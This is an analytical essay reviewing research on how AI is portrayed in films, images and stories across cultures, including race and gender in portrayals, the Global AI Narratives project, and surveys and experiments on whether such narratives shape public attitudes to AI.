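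"The Whiteness of AI" therefore adds two explanations for why AI is portrayed as White. The first is that the White racial frame associates intelligence, professional work and power with White people, and people imagine AI as having all three. Even when a story follows the pattern of a slave revolt, as in *Blade Runner*, the rebels are White because, the paper argues, a White audience cannot imagine Black machines surpassing it. The second is that the leisure of wealthy households depends heavily on the work of women of colour, and a White robot would let the owners keep that leisure without having those women in the house.

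The comparison with aliens is clever, but a defender of the simple answer could reply that aliens come from elsewhere, while in most of these films somebody in the film-makers' own society built the AI and might well have modelled it on the people around him. The explanation about intelligence has some independent support, since Cave and Dihal cite research finding that people still unconsciously associate Whiteness with intelligence. The explanation about servants is much more speculative, and they call it a hypothesis themselves. Advertisements that show White families enjoying household robots are consistent with it, but they are weak evidence because advertisers have used White families to sell nearly every kind of product.

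They suggest three harms. The portrayals could reinforce the prejudice behind them by influencing who considers a career in AI and whom employers hire. The portrayals could also place machines above people of colour in a social ranking, which would matter when a machine helps to make decisions about those people. They "speculate" that people might defer even more readily to a system they perceive as White. The third harm is that the portrayals could focus public concern on the jobs of White professionals, although marginalised groups are likely to be worse affected. They tested none of this and say both the explanations and the harms need further investigation. Dihal was less cautious in the University of Cambridge's announcement, where she predicted that AI's White image would make it harder for people of colour to build a career in the field.

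### Varied or diverse?

In *More than Skin Deep* (2021), the philosopher Shelley Park found the account too uniform and called for more attention to how Whiteness combines with gender and other characteristics, and to the many ways people script it. This is a serious objection to the explanation based on intelligence and power. The Terminator is a killer, the operating system in *Her* is a companion, and David in *A.I.* is a child who wants his mother to love him. If White machines can be all of these, their Whiteness can't always be a sign of superiority.

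Cave and Dihal replied in *Race and AI* (2021) that portrayals can be varied without being diverse. They argue that Western culture treats White people as representatives of humanity in general, so a machine that looks White can play almost any part. In their view, audiences see a person of colour as representing a whole race, and storytellers offer that person only the few parts that stereotypes allow. *Ex Machina* fits this argument quite well. Besides Ava, Nathan has built Kyoko, a robot who looks East Asian, waits on him and never speaks. Kyoko helps to kill Nathan, but only Ava escapes. Kyoko is evidence that not all film robots are White, but Cave and Dihal could answer that her part is the stereotypical silent servant.

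In their reply, *Race and AI*, the pair concede that White machines do not all have the typical attributes of AI to the same degree, and that many of these portrayals explore themes unrelated to technology, such as motherhood or mortality. Hermann says much the same about science fiction in general. But the original argument explained the machines' Whiteness mainly by what people believe about AI, while the reply relies more on the belief that White people can stand for anyone. That is close to the explanation that Whiteness is the default, which the pair had considered insufficient. The claim is also harder to refute now, because a powerful White robot and a pathetic one both seem to support it. Researchers could help test it by recording the apparent race and role of every machine in a random sample of films, to see whether the White ones have a wider range of roles.

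### A century of AI scientists on film

In *Who Makes AI?* (2023), Cave, Dihal, Eleanor Drage and Kerry McInerney, all of the Leverhulme centre, counted the genders of the people who build AI in films from 1920 to 2020, but not those of the machines. They began with 1,413 films that had earned a lot of money or won prizes. Barker, in *How do you picture AI scientists?*, adds that they used lists from publications such as *The Guardian*, *Science* and *Wired UK*, and defined AI as autonomous technology. The definition included *Metropolis* but excluded Frankenstein's monster. They found AI in 142 of the films, and 86 of those showed or mentioned somebody who had made it.

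There were 116 such makers, of whom 107 (92%) were male and nine (8%) female. The male total includes nine corporations led by men, as well as ten robots, aliens, animals and AIs, and one of the nine females is an emoji who runs a company in *The Emoji Movie*. The proportion is similar among humans alone, with seven women out of 95 (7%). No woman was the sole director of any of the 142 films, and women co-directed two. The researchers went by how directors presented themselves when a film came out, so they did not count the *Matrix* films, by the sisters Lana and Lilly Wachowski, as directed by women.

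Cave and colleagues compare the 8% with the 22% of real AI professionals who are women. The comparison is unfair to recent films because it sets a hundred years of cinema against the workforce of about 2020. All nine female characters appear in films from 1997 or later, so women's share since then must be higher than 8%. But it would reach 22% only if about 75 of the 116 makers appeared in films from before 1997, which seems unlikely.

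The researchers classed 38 of the 116 film characters as geniuses, and 37 of those were male. Five of the nine female characters are a man's employee, wife or daughter. In their report, the researchers write that three of the nine sacrifice themselves or are sacrificed for the plot. In a blog post, Cave and colleagues count four, adding Evelyn Caster from *Transcendence*. With so few female characters, this one decision raises the share from 33% to 44%.

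The researchers infer from these results that films are "likely to be discouraging women from entering the profession". The University of Cambridge said only, in its announcement, that the stereotype "may contribute" to the shortage of women in AI. The study did not measure anybody's career choices, so it tested neither claim. Its hypothesis, according to the abstract of the journal article *Who makes AI?*, was that women are underrepresented on screen. The researchers treated the effect of media portrayals on careers as already established.

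The support for the inference therefore comes from other people's work. Steinke (2017), in *Adolescent Girls' STEM Identity Formation and Media Images of STEM Professionals*, describes how popular media have created and maintained the stereotype that women are rarer and less talented in science and engineering. In one survey of 1,000 women, 18% named "perceptions" as the main thing that puts women off working in technology. In another, 63% of women in science and engineering said that Dana Scully, the scientist in *The X-Files*, was their role model. The blog post instead reports that 63% said Scully was a reason they went into science. That is a stronger claim, because a woman can adopt a role model after choosing her career. A survey of women who became scientists also cannot show how many would have done so without Scully.

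Cave and colleagues draw better evidence from research by Bian and others, who found that women lose interest in fields that emphasise brilliance. Films that keep presenting AI scientists as geniuses could plausibly have the same effect, but watching a film such as *Iron Man* is different from being told directly what a field requires. Testing the effect would require showing students different films and following what they chose to study. Barker nonetheless concluded that the team had "again proven that life imitates art", which a count of film characters cannot prove.

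### The stories that experts miss

Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 academics online in the summer of 2020 to ask which stories about AI were missing. The interviewees came from fields including computing, engineering, literature and the social sciences, and sixteen did not identify as male. They thought the dominant stories presented AI either as a threat or as a cure for everything, and they blamed the media, science fiction writers and large technology companies.

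Most of what interviewees found missing from AI stories was fairly ordinary. One pointed out that AI's benefits were often small and arose in factories, farms, supply chains and postal sorting, where neither storytellers nor the public spend much time. More than half wanted more stories about AI in art and creative work, and others mentioned health, education, community life and social justice. They also wanted people whom developers seldom consult to have a say. Stories in which AI is simply good or bad for everyone leave out differences like the one between a participant with very poor eyesight, who was longing for self-driving cars, and that person's partner, who hated the idea of them.

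Some interviewees admitted that many of the missing stories would be boring, which is again a problem of plot. A novelist could write well about a sorting office, but the interest would probably come from the people in it.

Chubb, Reed and Cowling acknowledge that they studied what experts believed about stories, not the stories themselves. An interviewee who calls a kind of story missing may not have come across it. One participant spoke of a "story crisis", but the researchers doubted that "crisis" was the right word for something so long-standing. The experts' views on which stories are realistic also date from 2020. Almost all thought superintelligence was more a matter for fiction, and one dismissed the idea that AI could substitute for people as nonsense, because it could do only narrowly defined tasks. AI has advanced so much since then that their views are a poor guide to which stories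 are far-fetched.

### Better Images of AI

The pictures that accompany news about AI are easier to change than Hollywood's films. Chubb and Raziye Buse Çetin called for better pictures in an LSE blog post, *We need better AI imagery for better science communication* (2022). They invited researchers to contribute to a Cambridge study of stock images that Dihal was leading.

The study was part of Better Images of AI, a non-profit collaboration coordinated by the charity We and AI. BBC Research & Development supplied images, research and web development. The Arts and Humanities Research Council, a UK public funder, paid for the Cambridge work. In 2022 the team held four roundtables and four workshops with more than 100 people from journalism, technology, policy and the arts. The result was a guide for editors and artists, Dihal and Duarte (2023), in *Better Images of AI*.

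The guide advises against using the colour blue, streams of descending code, brains, science fiction references, white robots, White men in suits, humanlike machines, and hands that imitate Michelangelo's *The Creation of Adam*. Humanlike machines are on the list because they suggest that AI acts of its own free will and so hide the people responsible for it. The guide also recommends that editors ask whether a picture shows only what the technology can do and includes the people who make and use it, whether the article needs a picture of AI at all, and which kind of AI the article is about. A photograph of a farm, for example, may illustrate an article on AI in farming better than a picture of a robot.

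Dihal and Duarte state that stock images "strongly influence" how non-experts understand a subject. The closest recent experiment tested words rather than images. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, found that humanlike language had at most modest immediate effects on the opinions of 815 participants. Some of the guide's reasoning is also out of date. Dihal and Duarte reject pictures of brains partly because AI technologies are "highly specialised", which no longer describes the best-known systems. Their advice against android bodies holds up better, since most AI is still software. But their rule about honesty now also applies to pictures that understate AI, since making it look like a modest office tool may mislead readers too.

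The collaboration also offers pictures that anyone can download free from Better Images of AI's *Images of AI library* and use with a credit. The library opened in December 2021, held 36 images by the end of the funded research, and gained another 30 in November 2023.

Most of the evidence that people use them comes from *Better Images of AI*, an entry in the database of the UK research funder UKRI, where the Cambridge team reported its own results in enough detail for an outsider to check. The team names *Time*, *The Washington Post* and *The Independent* as regular users, and also lists the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The Pulitzer Center, which supports journalism, replaced a humanlike picture of AI after the guide came out.

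Other evidence is weaker. The team estimated that the library's pictures had been used 261,000 times by March 2024, but that is the number of Google News results for "better images of AI", and nobody could have checked that each result contained one of the pictures. The team also reported that a House of Lords communications officer had learned of the guide too late to use it for an animation about autonomous weapons. They took this as a strong sign that she would work differently next time.

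There are signs of later use too. AIhub's *Hanna Barakat's image collection the paradoxes of depicting diversity in AI history* (2025) describes seven images that the Leverhulme centre commissioned. The design group AIxDESIGN links to Dihal and Duarte's guide in its *Archival Images of AI Playbook*, a toolkit for people who want to make their own pictures. The guide in turn links to AIhub and AIxDESIGN, so neither is a complete outsider. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Better Images of AI*, a directory entry last modified in March 2026, lists the collaboration as active. Editors at large news organisations have used the pictures, but none of these sources gives the share of articles about AI that were illustrated with an android before the library opened, or the share that are now.

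## Extending the research beyond the English-speaking West

The 2018 joint report covered English-language stories, most of them British or American. Both partners were British, which probably explains much of this, but the researchers also thought these stories mattered more than others. Dihal, Hollanek and colleagues (2021) write in *Imagining a Future with Intelligent Machines* that a small number of Western stories, including *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*, have had far more influence than the rest. In Research Comms Podcast's *Interview with AI expert, Dr Kanta Dihal*, Dihal added that Hollywood's stories reach other countries together with new technology. People there may already have much older ideas about intelligent machines, and she thought the clash between these ideas and Hollywood's led to misunderstanding.

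The Global AI Narratives project, which Dihal directed, set out to collect those other ideas. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Global AI Narratives*, the record of one of the project's two main grants, gives a start date of 1 December 2018, but the first workshop had already taken place in Tokyo on 12 September, with Toshie Takahashi of Waseda University as the local partner. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Global AI Narratives*, an early project page, describes planned one- or two-day meetings in each region for media scholars, artists, AI researchers, philosophers and anthropologists.

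In 2018 Dihal presented an ambitious first timetable for *Global AI Narratives*, with workshops in Japan, Singapore, Africa, South America, South Asia and China by the spring of 2019 and a book in 2021. The Templeton grant was for ten workshops with a report from each, and by 2021 the team was speaking of a series of eleven. The Cairo workshop was held in October 2019, its report appeared in 2021, and the book came out in 2023. Participants in Cairo could speak in English or Arabic, but the book is in English, so the project has done more to bring other people's stories to English speakers than to start a conversation in other languages.

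### Twenty-five chapters

Cave and Dihal edited *Imagining AI* (Oxford University Press, 2023), which the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence calls the culmination of the project. After an introduction and a comparison of what "AI" means in different cultures, the book has six chapters on Europe, six on the Americas and the Pacific, four on Africa, the Middle East and South Asia together, and seven on East and Southeast Asia. This balance is odd for a project about underrepresented regions, since China alone has four chapters, as many as Africa, the Middle East and South Asia combined.

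Two of the book's chapters cover sub-Saharan Africa. Abeba Birhane's is "Algorithmic Colonization of Africa", and Rachel Adams writes about the ogbanje, a spirit child in Igbo tradition who repeatedly dies and is reborn. The Latin American chapters include Edward King's on Afrofuturism and algorithmic racism in Brazil and Macarena Areco's on recent Chilean science fiction. As some of these titles suggest, the book is as much about who controls the technology as about what robots might do.

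### Desert and oasis in the Arab world

A chapter in the book and the Cairo report both cover the Middle East and North Africa. Dihal and colleagues wrote the report with economists at the American University in Cairo. People in the region built automata long before anyone wrote science fiction. Hero of Alexandria described a moving shrine and theatre in the first century, and three brothers in Baghdad, the Banu Musa, later explained how to make nearly a hundred ingenious devices. In "The City of Brass", a tale from the *1001 Nights*, a brass horseman shows travellers the way to the city.

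Like most medieval stories, these looked back to a golden age. Later, while Europeans were conquering other parts of the world, Western writers began to set their ideal societies in a future created by science. (The Cairo report credits this outlook partly to Roger Bacon in the sixteenth century, presumably meaning Francis Bacon, since Roger lived in the thirteenth.) After Napoleon's expedition to Egypt in 1798, Western scholars described the region's previous five or six centuries as a long decline, and many people there came to believe it. Dihal and colleagues see a modern version of this belief in what they call the "technology desert", a supposed lack of resources, innovation and ideas. In this view, Dubai and Abu Dhabi are oases, although the state there has hired Western designers for projects such as the Museum of the Future.

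The team's report contains many counterexamples to its own claim that exploitation and conflict "stripped colonized countries of their ability to imagine their own future", so the claim can't be literally true. The Egyptian television series *Al Nihaya* ("The End") is set in 2120 and borrows heavily from *Blade Runner*, *The Terminator* and *Star Wars*, but in its future the United States has fallen apart and Arab states have won a war for Jerusalem. *Speculative Data Futures*, three short stories by Arab women, is more cautious. In one story, Palestinian women use a mapping app to move safely around their city. In another, refugees carry implanted chips that collect their memories so that Syria can be rebuilt. In the third, the Egyptian government keeps a database on sexual harassment, and the danger comes from the people who hold the data rather than from a machine pursuing its own goals.

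It is hard to say what attitude to AI these stories support. Speakers in Cairo worried mostly about inequality. The anthropologist Yasmine Moataz, for example, mentioned the immigrant taxi drivers in Dubai whom driverless cars might replace. Religion hardly came up, though somebody asked whether a driverless car could comply with sharia, and nobody answered. The team presents this as a correction to Western expectations. It is some evidence, but scholars and artists at a university workshop can't speak for a region of over 340 million people.

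Politics also seems to have influenced the stories. Under President Nasser, Egypt took the Soviet Union as its model of a modern country and hoped to have a space agency, and Egyptian film-makers produced *A Trip to the Moon* (1959). After 1973 his successor Sadat turned to the United States. If governments' alliances change the futures that people imagine, a match between a country's stories and its policies doesn't show that the stories came first.

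Dihal and colleagues conclude that narratives influence AI significantly in the region, but less explicitly than in English-speaking countries. They argue that researchers must therefore look beyond novels, films and news to things like online communities and start-ups. Their examples include Halan, which lets Egyptians hail tuktuks, and Swvl, which lets them book buses. Both companies are good evidence that Egyptians adapt technology to local needs. But the project already defined narratives very broadly, and if a bus-booking service can express one, almost any business could be used to confirm the claim.

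### More than one Chinese view

Two of the four chapters on China in *Imagining AI* are about philosophy, including how thinkers before the Qin dynasty, which began in 221 BC, viewed machinery. The other two follow Chinese science fiction from antiquity to recent years. Rees reports in *Uncanny Valets* that 65% of Chinese respondents to a 2018 survey expected robots and AI to improve job opportunities. Rees, who had reviewed the project's first report, asks whether culture, politics, industry, history or religion is responsible. The chapters could be read as an explanation of this optimism, but the respondents had also lived through decades of very rapid economic growth, which may be enough to make people hopeful about jobs.

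More recent research has found disagreement within China. *AI Imaginaries in Asia* (Schneider and Yu, 2025) introduces ten studies of how people in Asia imagine AI. Yi Yang compared entrepreneurs and employees in China's internet industry, which was in a downturn when generative AI arrived. The entrepreneurs issued manifestos about a new technological era, while employees thought about AI in terms of their own work, and some joked at the companies' expense. Jiaxi Hou read national and local policies on the metaverse, in which AI has a large part, and found them ambiguous and inconsistent.

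These studies don't show that the philosophical chapters are wrong, since an old idea could still affect what both bosses and workers take for granted. But connecting a text from before 221 BC to a survey answer in 2018 would require evidence of how the idea was passed on, such as what pupils learn at school or which books engineers say they had in mind.

### Doraemon and the Terminator

The project's best-known comparison is between Britain and Japan. In the podcast, Dihal called Doraemon, a blue robot cat from the future, Japan's great mascot of AI. Astro Boy, the friendly robot hero of Tezuka Osamu's comics, appeared a generation earlier, and she described him as "very much the opposite of the Terminator". She said "Yes, absolutely" when the interviewer asked whether such stories affect how societies respond to new AI.

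The Cairo report, quoting the project's web page on its Tokyo workshop, argues that Japanese stories come from a philosophical tradition that emphasises the connections between humans, animals and machines. They therefore tend to show machines as friends and helpers, and are less concerned with rebellion or lost jobs.

Japanese engineers have tried to build companion robots that express *kokoro*, or heart, as the anthropologist Daniel White describes in Anthropology News. They include Palro, a conversation partner for old people, and Sony's robot dog AIBO, sold from 1999 to 2006 and brought back in 2018. White and Hirofumi Katsuno wrote the chapter on Japan in *Imagining AI*. Their *Artificial emotional intelligence beyond East and West* (2022) compares two fields that give machines emotional abilities, affective computing, which began around the North Atlantic in the 1990s, and *kansei*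 engineering, which began in Japan in the 1980s. They found that engineers build some cultural differences into such systems and leave others out.

All this fits the idea of a nation that likes robots, but other researchers have asked who promotes that idea. Šabanović (2014) interviewed and observed robotics researchers in Japan, including people who worked on PARO, a robot seal. She found that they appealed to Japanese culture to justify their research and to help the public accept it. They would have less need to do this if everybody in Japan already welcomed robots. Berthin, in *Touch Future x ROBOT*, notes that many people in Japan and abroad believe the Japanese have a special affinity for robots, but also that the state hopes robots can help with an ageing population. In an interview with the anthropologist Jennifer Robertson for CaMP Anthropology, White remarked that some people in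 Japan find officials' and engineers' vision of a harmonious future with robots rather creepy.

A study by Diletta Fabiani, one of those that Schneider and Yu introduce, supports these doubts. Fabiani read Japanese government documents and parliamentary debates about AI from 2021 to 2024. Ministers presented Japan as open to AI, and AI as a remedy for the country's shrinking, ageing population. She concluded that the government is pushing AI forward more than the public is.

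The two countries' stories are also less different than the two mascots suggest, though they probably do differ in degree. Victor Marquet-Saget studied five animated works, from *Astroboy* (1980) to *Pluto* (2023), and found that anime often sets friendly AIs beside the fear that a creature will turn on its maker. Dihal said that the films with the most influence on the British public were *The Terminator*, *A.I.* and *I, Robot*. The robot child in *A.I.* is not a killer, and in *I, Robot* a robot called Sonny helps the detective defeat the computer.

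### What the surveys show

The Japanese are not among the keenest supporters of AI, as we would expect if growing up with stories about friendly robots led people to welcome it. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) gives the share of people in more than 30 countries who agreed with eight statements about AI in 2025. Agreement was very high in Indonesia and China, and consistently among the lowest in Japan. The statements cover nervousness as well as excitement, so the Japanese seem reserved about AI, not hostile to it. That would fit a weaker version of Dihal's claim, in which friendly stories reduce fear without creating enthusiasm. It could also be an effect of the method, because people in some countries are more likely than others to agree with any survey statement.

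Britain fits the contrast better. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that in the company's 2026 survey of 32 countries, 62% of Britons said that products and services using AI made them nervous, compared with an average of 50%. In general, people in Asia and Latin America were more excited, and people in Europe and North America were more nervous. But Latin Americans watch Hollywood films too, and Arab viewers have grown up with both *The Terminator* and *Grendizer*, a Japanese series about a giant robot. Exposure to *The Terminator* can't fully explain the difference if so many people who have seen it are hopeful.

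In an earlier edition of the survey, covering 30 countries, 52% were excited about AI and 53% were nervous. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* concludes that excitement "seems tied to economic outlooks". This is only a correlation, and it could run in either direction, since people who are excited about AI may expect it to make the economy grow. But the same pattern appears within the Arab world. Dihal and colleagues write that differences in wealth and politics affect how Arab countries see innovation, and the rich Gulf states are ahead in adopting AI.

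Changes in attitudes over time also make stories look less important. Stanford HAI found that between 2024 and 2025 nervousness about AI rose faster in India than in any other country surveyed. Indian novels and films can't have changed that much in a year. News coverage, which counts as a narrative under the project's definition, can change that quickly, but so can people's experience of the job market. Dihal herself mentioned other possible causes in the podcast: technological unemployment is a more pressing issue in India, and Japan needs carers for its old people. She claimed that friendly stories make care robots easier to accept in Japan, which is more plausible than the claim that they explain Japanese attitudes to AI in general.

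The results also depend on how the question is asked. Ipsos asked about excitement and nervousness separately, so people could report both. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), which covered Americans and 28,333 adults outside the United States, asked whether people were more excited or more concerned. Futurism's *Désabusé et Méfiant* reports that people who were more excited than concerned were not the largest group in any country, including Japan. About half of adults in Japan, Germany and France had heard a lot about AI, compared with only 14% in India and 12% in Kenya. Indian and Japanese respondents may therefore have had rather different things in mind when they answered the same question. Pew also asked whom people trusted to regulate AI: their own country, the European Union, the United States or China. Trust could matter a great deal, because people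 who expect the authorities to control AI have less reason to worry about it.

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to ask people which stories they know, then compare people of similar age, job and trust in government within one country. Comparing national averages isn't enough, because Japan differs from Britain in too many ways at once. On present evidence, economic expectations seem to explain how hopeful a country is better than stories do. Stories may have more effect on which machines people picture and whether they would want one in the house.

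### When a contrast becomes a stereotype

In Gareth Edwards's film *The Creator*, a West that fears technology makes war on an Asia that lives in peace with AI. The film builds its plot on the project's contrast and came out in 2023, the same year as *Imagining AI*. Schneider and Yu place it in a tradition of "techno-Orientalism", in which Western authors use Asia as an exotic setting for their own hopes and fears about technology. Even friendly generalisations, such as the claim that the Japanese treat robots as friends, can support this habit. They also leave out Chinese employees who make fun of AI and Japanese pensioners who would prefer a human carer.

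The researchers knew about the problem. Dihal and colleagues point out that Europeans invented the term "Middle East" for their own strategic purposes, and that nearly two-thirds of the world's Muslims live in the Asia-Pacific region, so "Arab" and "Muslim" are not interchangeable. They say their themes hold for most of the region's cultures "but certainly not all". In *Imagining AI*, Cave and Dihal included several authors writing about different subjects in China, and some chapters cover a single writer or work, such as Stanisław Lem or the Italian comic *Ranxerox*. The subtitle of Katsuno and White's chapter on Japan refers to "the politics of cultural difference", which suggests that they treat cultural difference as something people argue over and use.

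These are sensible precautions, but the book's arrangement undermines them. The only chapter on South Asia is about the fiction of Satyajit Ray, a Bengali writer and film-maker, so readers who want to know how India imagines AI have only his work to go on. Critics of generalisation also find it hard to avoid. Schneider and Yu end their introduction by saying that Asian perspectives value "relational ethics, moral governance, and social harmony", soon after describing workers' satire and inconsistent policies.

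### What changed in the first conclusions

The global research makes it harder to accept that the fear of a robot uprising follows from the hope for capable servants alone, as Cave and Dihal's reasoning about control suggests. If it did, the fear should be just as common in Japan, where Doraemon is a very capable helper. By the project's own account it is less common there, so much of the explanation must lie in history and culture. The fear does occur in Egypt, where publications of the Egyptian Society for Science Fiction, founded in 2012, deal with AI's revolt against humanity and with love between humans and robots. It is unclear whether Egyptian writers arrived at these themes independently or took them from Hollywood.

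Other findings also applied outside the West. Storytellers and engineers in the Arab world also give AI a human form, often a stereotyped one. Ruby, a robot in a 1980s Egyptian comedy sketch, is a woman who carries out household orders. The first Arabic-speaking robot, from a laboratory in the United Arab Emirates, resembles the philosopher Ibn Sina, and an Egyptian bank gave its chatbot a man's name, Zaki. In China, Christina Kefala found that humanoid robots and digital characters on social media are often exaggeratedly feminine. These examples are consistent with the first report's view that people find it natural to imagine intelligent beings as human.

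In 2018, the idea of narrative injustice was mainly about women and people of colour in Western countries. Speakers in Cairo extended it to whole regions whose people import both the films and the software. Some of the harms they described have little to do with stories. For example, language software from abroad may fail on Arabic.

The team's claims about cause and effect became stronger over time. The 2018 report mostly described what portrayals "may" do. Three years later, Dihal and colleagues wrote that the visions in *The Terminator* and *I, Robot* "have shaped the implementation of AI technologies across the globe". Research in many countries could have tested this by checking whether places with different stories also used or regulated AI differently, after accounting for wealth and politics. The workshops instead collected stories and expert opinion, and the Cairo report gives no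 example of an AI system that anyone built or used differently because of either film.

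## Whether stories change what the public believes

The Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal had also worked with Kate Coughlan of the BBC on *Scary Robots*, a study of what people in the UK thought AI was, which claims about it they had heard, and how they felt about those claims.

### What the British public said

The market research company GfK ran the survey online for the BBC. The 1,078 respondents came from a panel of over 20,000, and the researchers weighted the answers to match the UK population. 85% of respondents said they had heard of AI. The rest were asked nothing more about it, so the later results come from roughly 900 people and leave out those who knew least.

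The researchers first asked respondents to explain AI as they would to a friend, and 622 wrote an answer. Of these answers, 42% contained a plausible definition, in which computers do things like learning or making decisions. This was more than the researchers had expected. Robots came up in 25% of the answers. Some people expressed anxiety instead of explaining AI, and 36 answers were little more than a word such as "scary" or "creepy".

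Everyone then read a short definition of AI and eight claims in random order, one for each heading in the hopes-and-fears scheme. They said which claims they had come across in the media or in conversation. They scored each claim twice, once from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited) and once for how likely they thought it was to come true. The researchers counted scores of 1 to 3 as "concerned" or "unlikely" and scores of 8 to 10 as "excited" or "likely".

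| What AI might do | Had heard it | Concerned | Excited | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease: make daily life easier by doing more tasks | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% | 5% |
| Obsolescence: make people over-reliant and replace them in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% | 12% |
| Dominance: strengthen the military with smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% | 7% |
| Uprising: enable computers to become more powerful than people | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% | 16% |
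| Gratification: become the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% | 26% |
| Alienation: become better company than humans | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% | 25% |
| Immortality: revolutionise medicine so that people live forever | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% | 28% |
| Inhumanity: enhance bodies until people are more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% | 30% |

Only ease and immortality excited more people than they worried. Stronger armed forces and a perfect artificial friend, which the scheme treats as hopes, worried more people than they excited. The researchers also published average scores, but some are hard to reconcile with these percentages. Immortality, for example, averaged 7 out of 10, although nearly as many people were concerned about it as were excited.

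Fewer than half of respondents thought any one of ease, dominance, obsolescence and uprising was likely, although *Scary Robots* says "most respondents" did. For each of the four, more people called it likely than unlikely. The 30% who called uprising likely were not necessarily expecting a revolt, because the description they read said only that computers might become more powerful than us. In each age group, between 20% and 23% thought this would affect them personally in their lifetime.

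The claim about obsolescence combined over-reliance, jobs, relationships and socialising, so the 51% who were concerned may have been thinking of any of these. The researchers acknowledged that they had mistakenly conflated obsolescence with alienation.

Cave, Coughlan and Dihal took the results as some evidence for their four pairs, because similar numbers of people had heard the hope and the fear in each. The figures for ease and obsolescence fit this well, at two points apart. But uprising was 14 points ahead of dominance, the hope it is paired with, while immortality and gratification, which come from different pairs, were only three points apart.

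Of the people surveyed, 61.8% disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. Some said they were too old to matter, and others said the technology would advance whatever anybody did. About 30% mentioned their lack of expertise, and about as many said that nobody wanted their opinion. "Who is going to ask me?" one of them wrote. This sense of powerlessness was unrelated to which of the eight claims a person had heard. If frightening stories caused it, people who had heard more of them would probably have felt more powerless.

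### Why the survey cannot identify a cause

The survey is good evidence that many British people were worried about AI before they had used a modern chatbot, but it doesn't show where the worry came from. The researchers didn't ask what people watched or read, and their question about recognition didn't separate the media from conversation. Someone who had read a newspaper article about automation would therefore give the same answer as someone who had seen *The Terminator*.

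Only 14 people mentioned fiction when they explained AI. Six named *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, and just two named *The Terminator*. Films may still have influenced people's views, because people often forget where an idea came from, and the question was about AI, not its portrayal. The researchers thought the number was too small to support any conclusion and recommended interviewing people about their sources.

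They were also puzzled that respondents with lower incomes and less education were less likely to have heard the claim about uprising (39%, against 47% of the better-off group), despite the tabloids' pictures of the Terminator. Perhaps readers ignore such pictures, or don't connect a film robot with a sentence about powerful computers.

### Do people who watch science fiction fear AI more?

Americans who often watch science fiction seem to support AI more than those who don't watch it. We might expect the opposite if films about dangerous machines made people afraid. In March 2020, according to the University of Delaware, 67% of frequent viewers wanted more done to develop AI, compared with 55% of those who didn't watch science fiction. Frequent viewers were also more likely to think that AI would benefit society.

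These figures don't show that science fiction makes people like AI either, since someone who enjoys technology may both watch *Star Trek* and support AI research. Researchers can get closer to a cause by comparing people who are alike in other ways and seeing whether their opinions later diverge. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) did this with the same survey in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*. The first round had 1,936 adults from a nationally representative panel, and 1,205 of them answered again about six months later. Both times they said how far they supported developing AI, funding research on it and banning it, and the researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 to 4.

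Science fiction viewing had no significant relation to support for AI in the first round, after allowing for age, sex, education, politics, religion and other characteristics. Nor did it predict a change in support over the following six months. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the most frequent viewers could have been anywhere from 0.1 points less favourable to 0.2 points more favourable than people who hardly ever watched. These differences are small on a scale of 0 to 4, so science fiction is unlikely to have turned its audience against AI.

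The effect may depend on what else people do. Frequent viewers tended to become more favourable if they also followed technology news, and less favourable if they often talked about technology with friends or family. But adding these combinations to the analysis explained less than 1% more of the differences between people, and the pattern could easily look different in another sample.

Brewer and colleagues had also asked what first came to mind when people thought of AI. About 11% mentioned science fiction, most often the *Terminator* films. Frequent viewers were more likely to mention it, but not more likely to describe AI as a danger. People who mentioned science fiction were also no more hostile to AI than others. For at least some of them, the Terminator was probably just the best-known example of AI.

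A defender of the project could reply that heavy and light viewers of science fiction may hardly differ in how much the idea of the killer robot has influenced them, because nearly everybody has already absorbed it, including people who never watch science fiction. This is a fair point, and no survey of present-day adults can rule it out. But an influence that is the same for everyone cannot explain why one person fears AI and another doesn't, or why opinion changes from year to year. It could only help to explain the general level of fear, and we have no population unexposed to the stories for comparison.

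### Pictures and films

Experiments solve part of this problem, because the researchers decide who sees what. The largest experiment on pictures was part of the first round of the same American survey. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) gave all 1,936 respondents a definition of AI and randomly assigned them to see no picture, Amazon's and Apple's voice assistants, two friendly-looking robots, or film villains (a Terminator, the logo of Skynet, and Ultron, the murderous AI from an *Avengers* film). Respondents also read a sentence praising AI, a sentence warning against it, both or neither.

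The pictures alone made no significant difference to support for AI, but they had a small effect in combination with the text. Support was lowest, at 2.22 on the scale from 0 to 4, among people who saw the villains and read the warning. It was highest, at 2.70, among those who saw the voice assistants and read the praise. This gap overstates the effect of the pictures, because it compares the two most extreme of the 16 groups, and those two also read different texts. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people were unsure what to conclude from a picture until they read the text. The researchers measured opinions immediately afterwards, so they could not tell whether the effect lasted.

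The result is fairly reassuring for anyone worried about newspapers that illustrate articles on AI with pictures of the Terminator. A picture may strengthen the effect of an alarming article, but it seems to do little by itself. We can't tell from the experiment what happens to someone who sees such pictures every week for years.

Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested the effect of science fiction more directly. They wrote on the politics site Good Authority that they had asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular science fiction films and series they had seen, including several about killer robots. Half answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons, and half afterwards. If thinking about these films increases fear, those asked about them first should have been more opposed to the weapons, but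 overall the two groups did not differ significantly.

The exception was people who had seen many of the films. They were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons, and the reminder strengthened their opposition. The authors conclude that fiction may influence devoted fans but has no measurable effect on the rest of the population. I would hesitate to accept the claim about fans if it rested on viewing alone, since people choose their own films, but the order of the questions was random.

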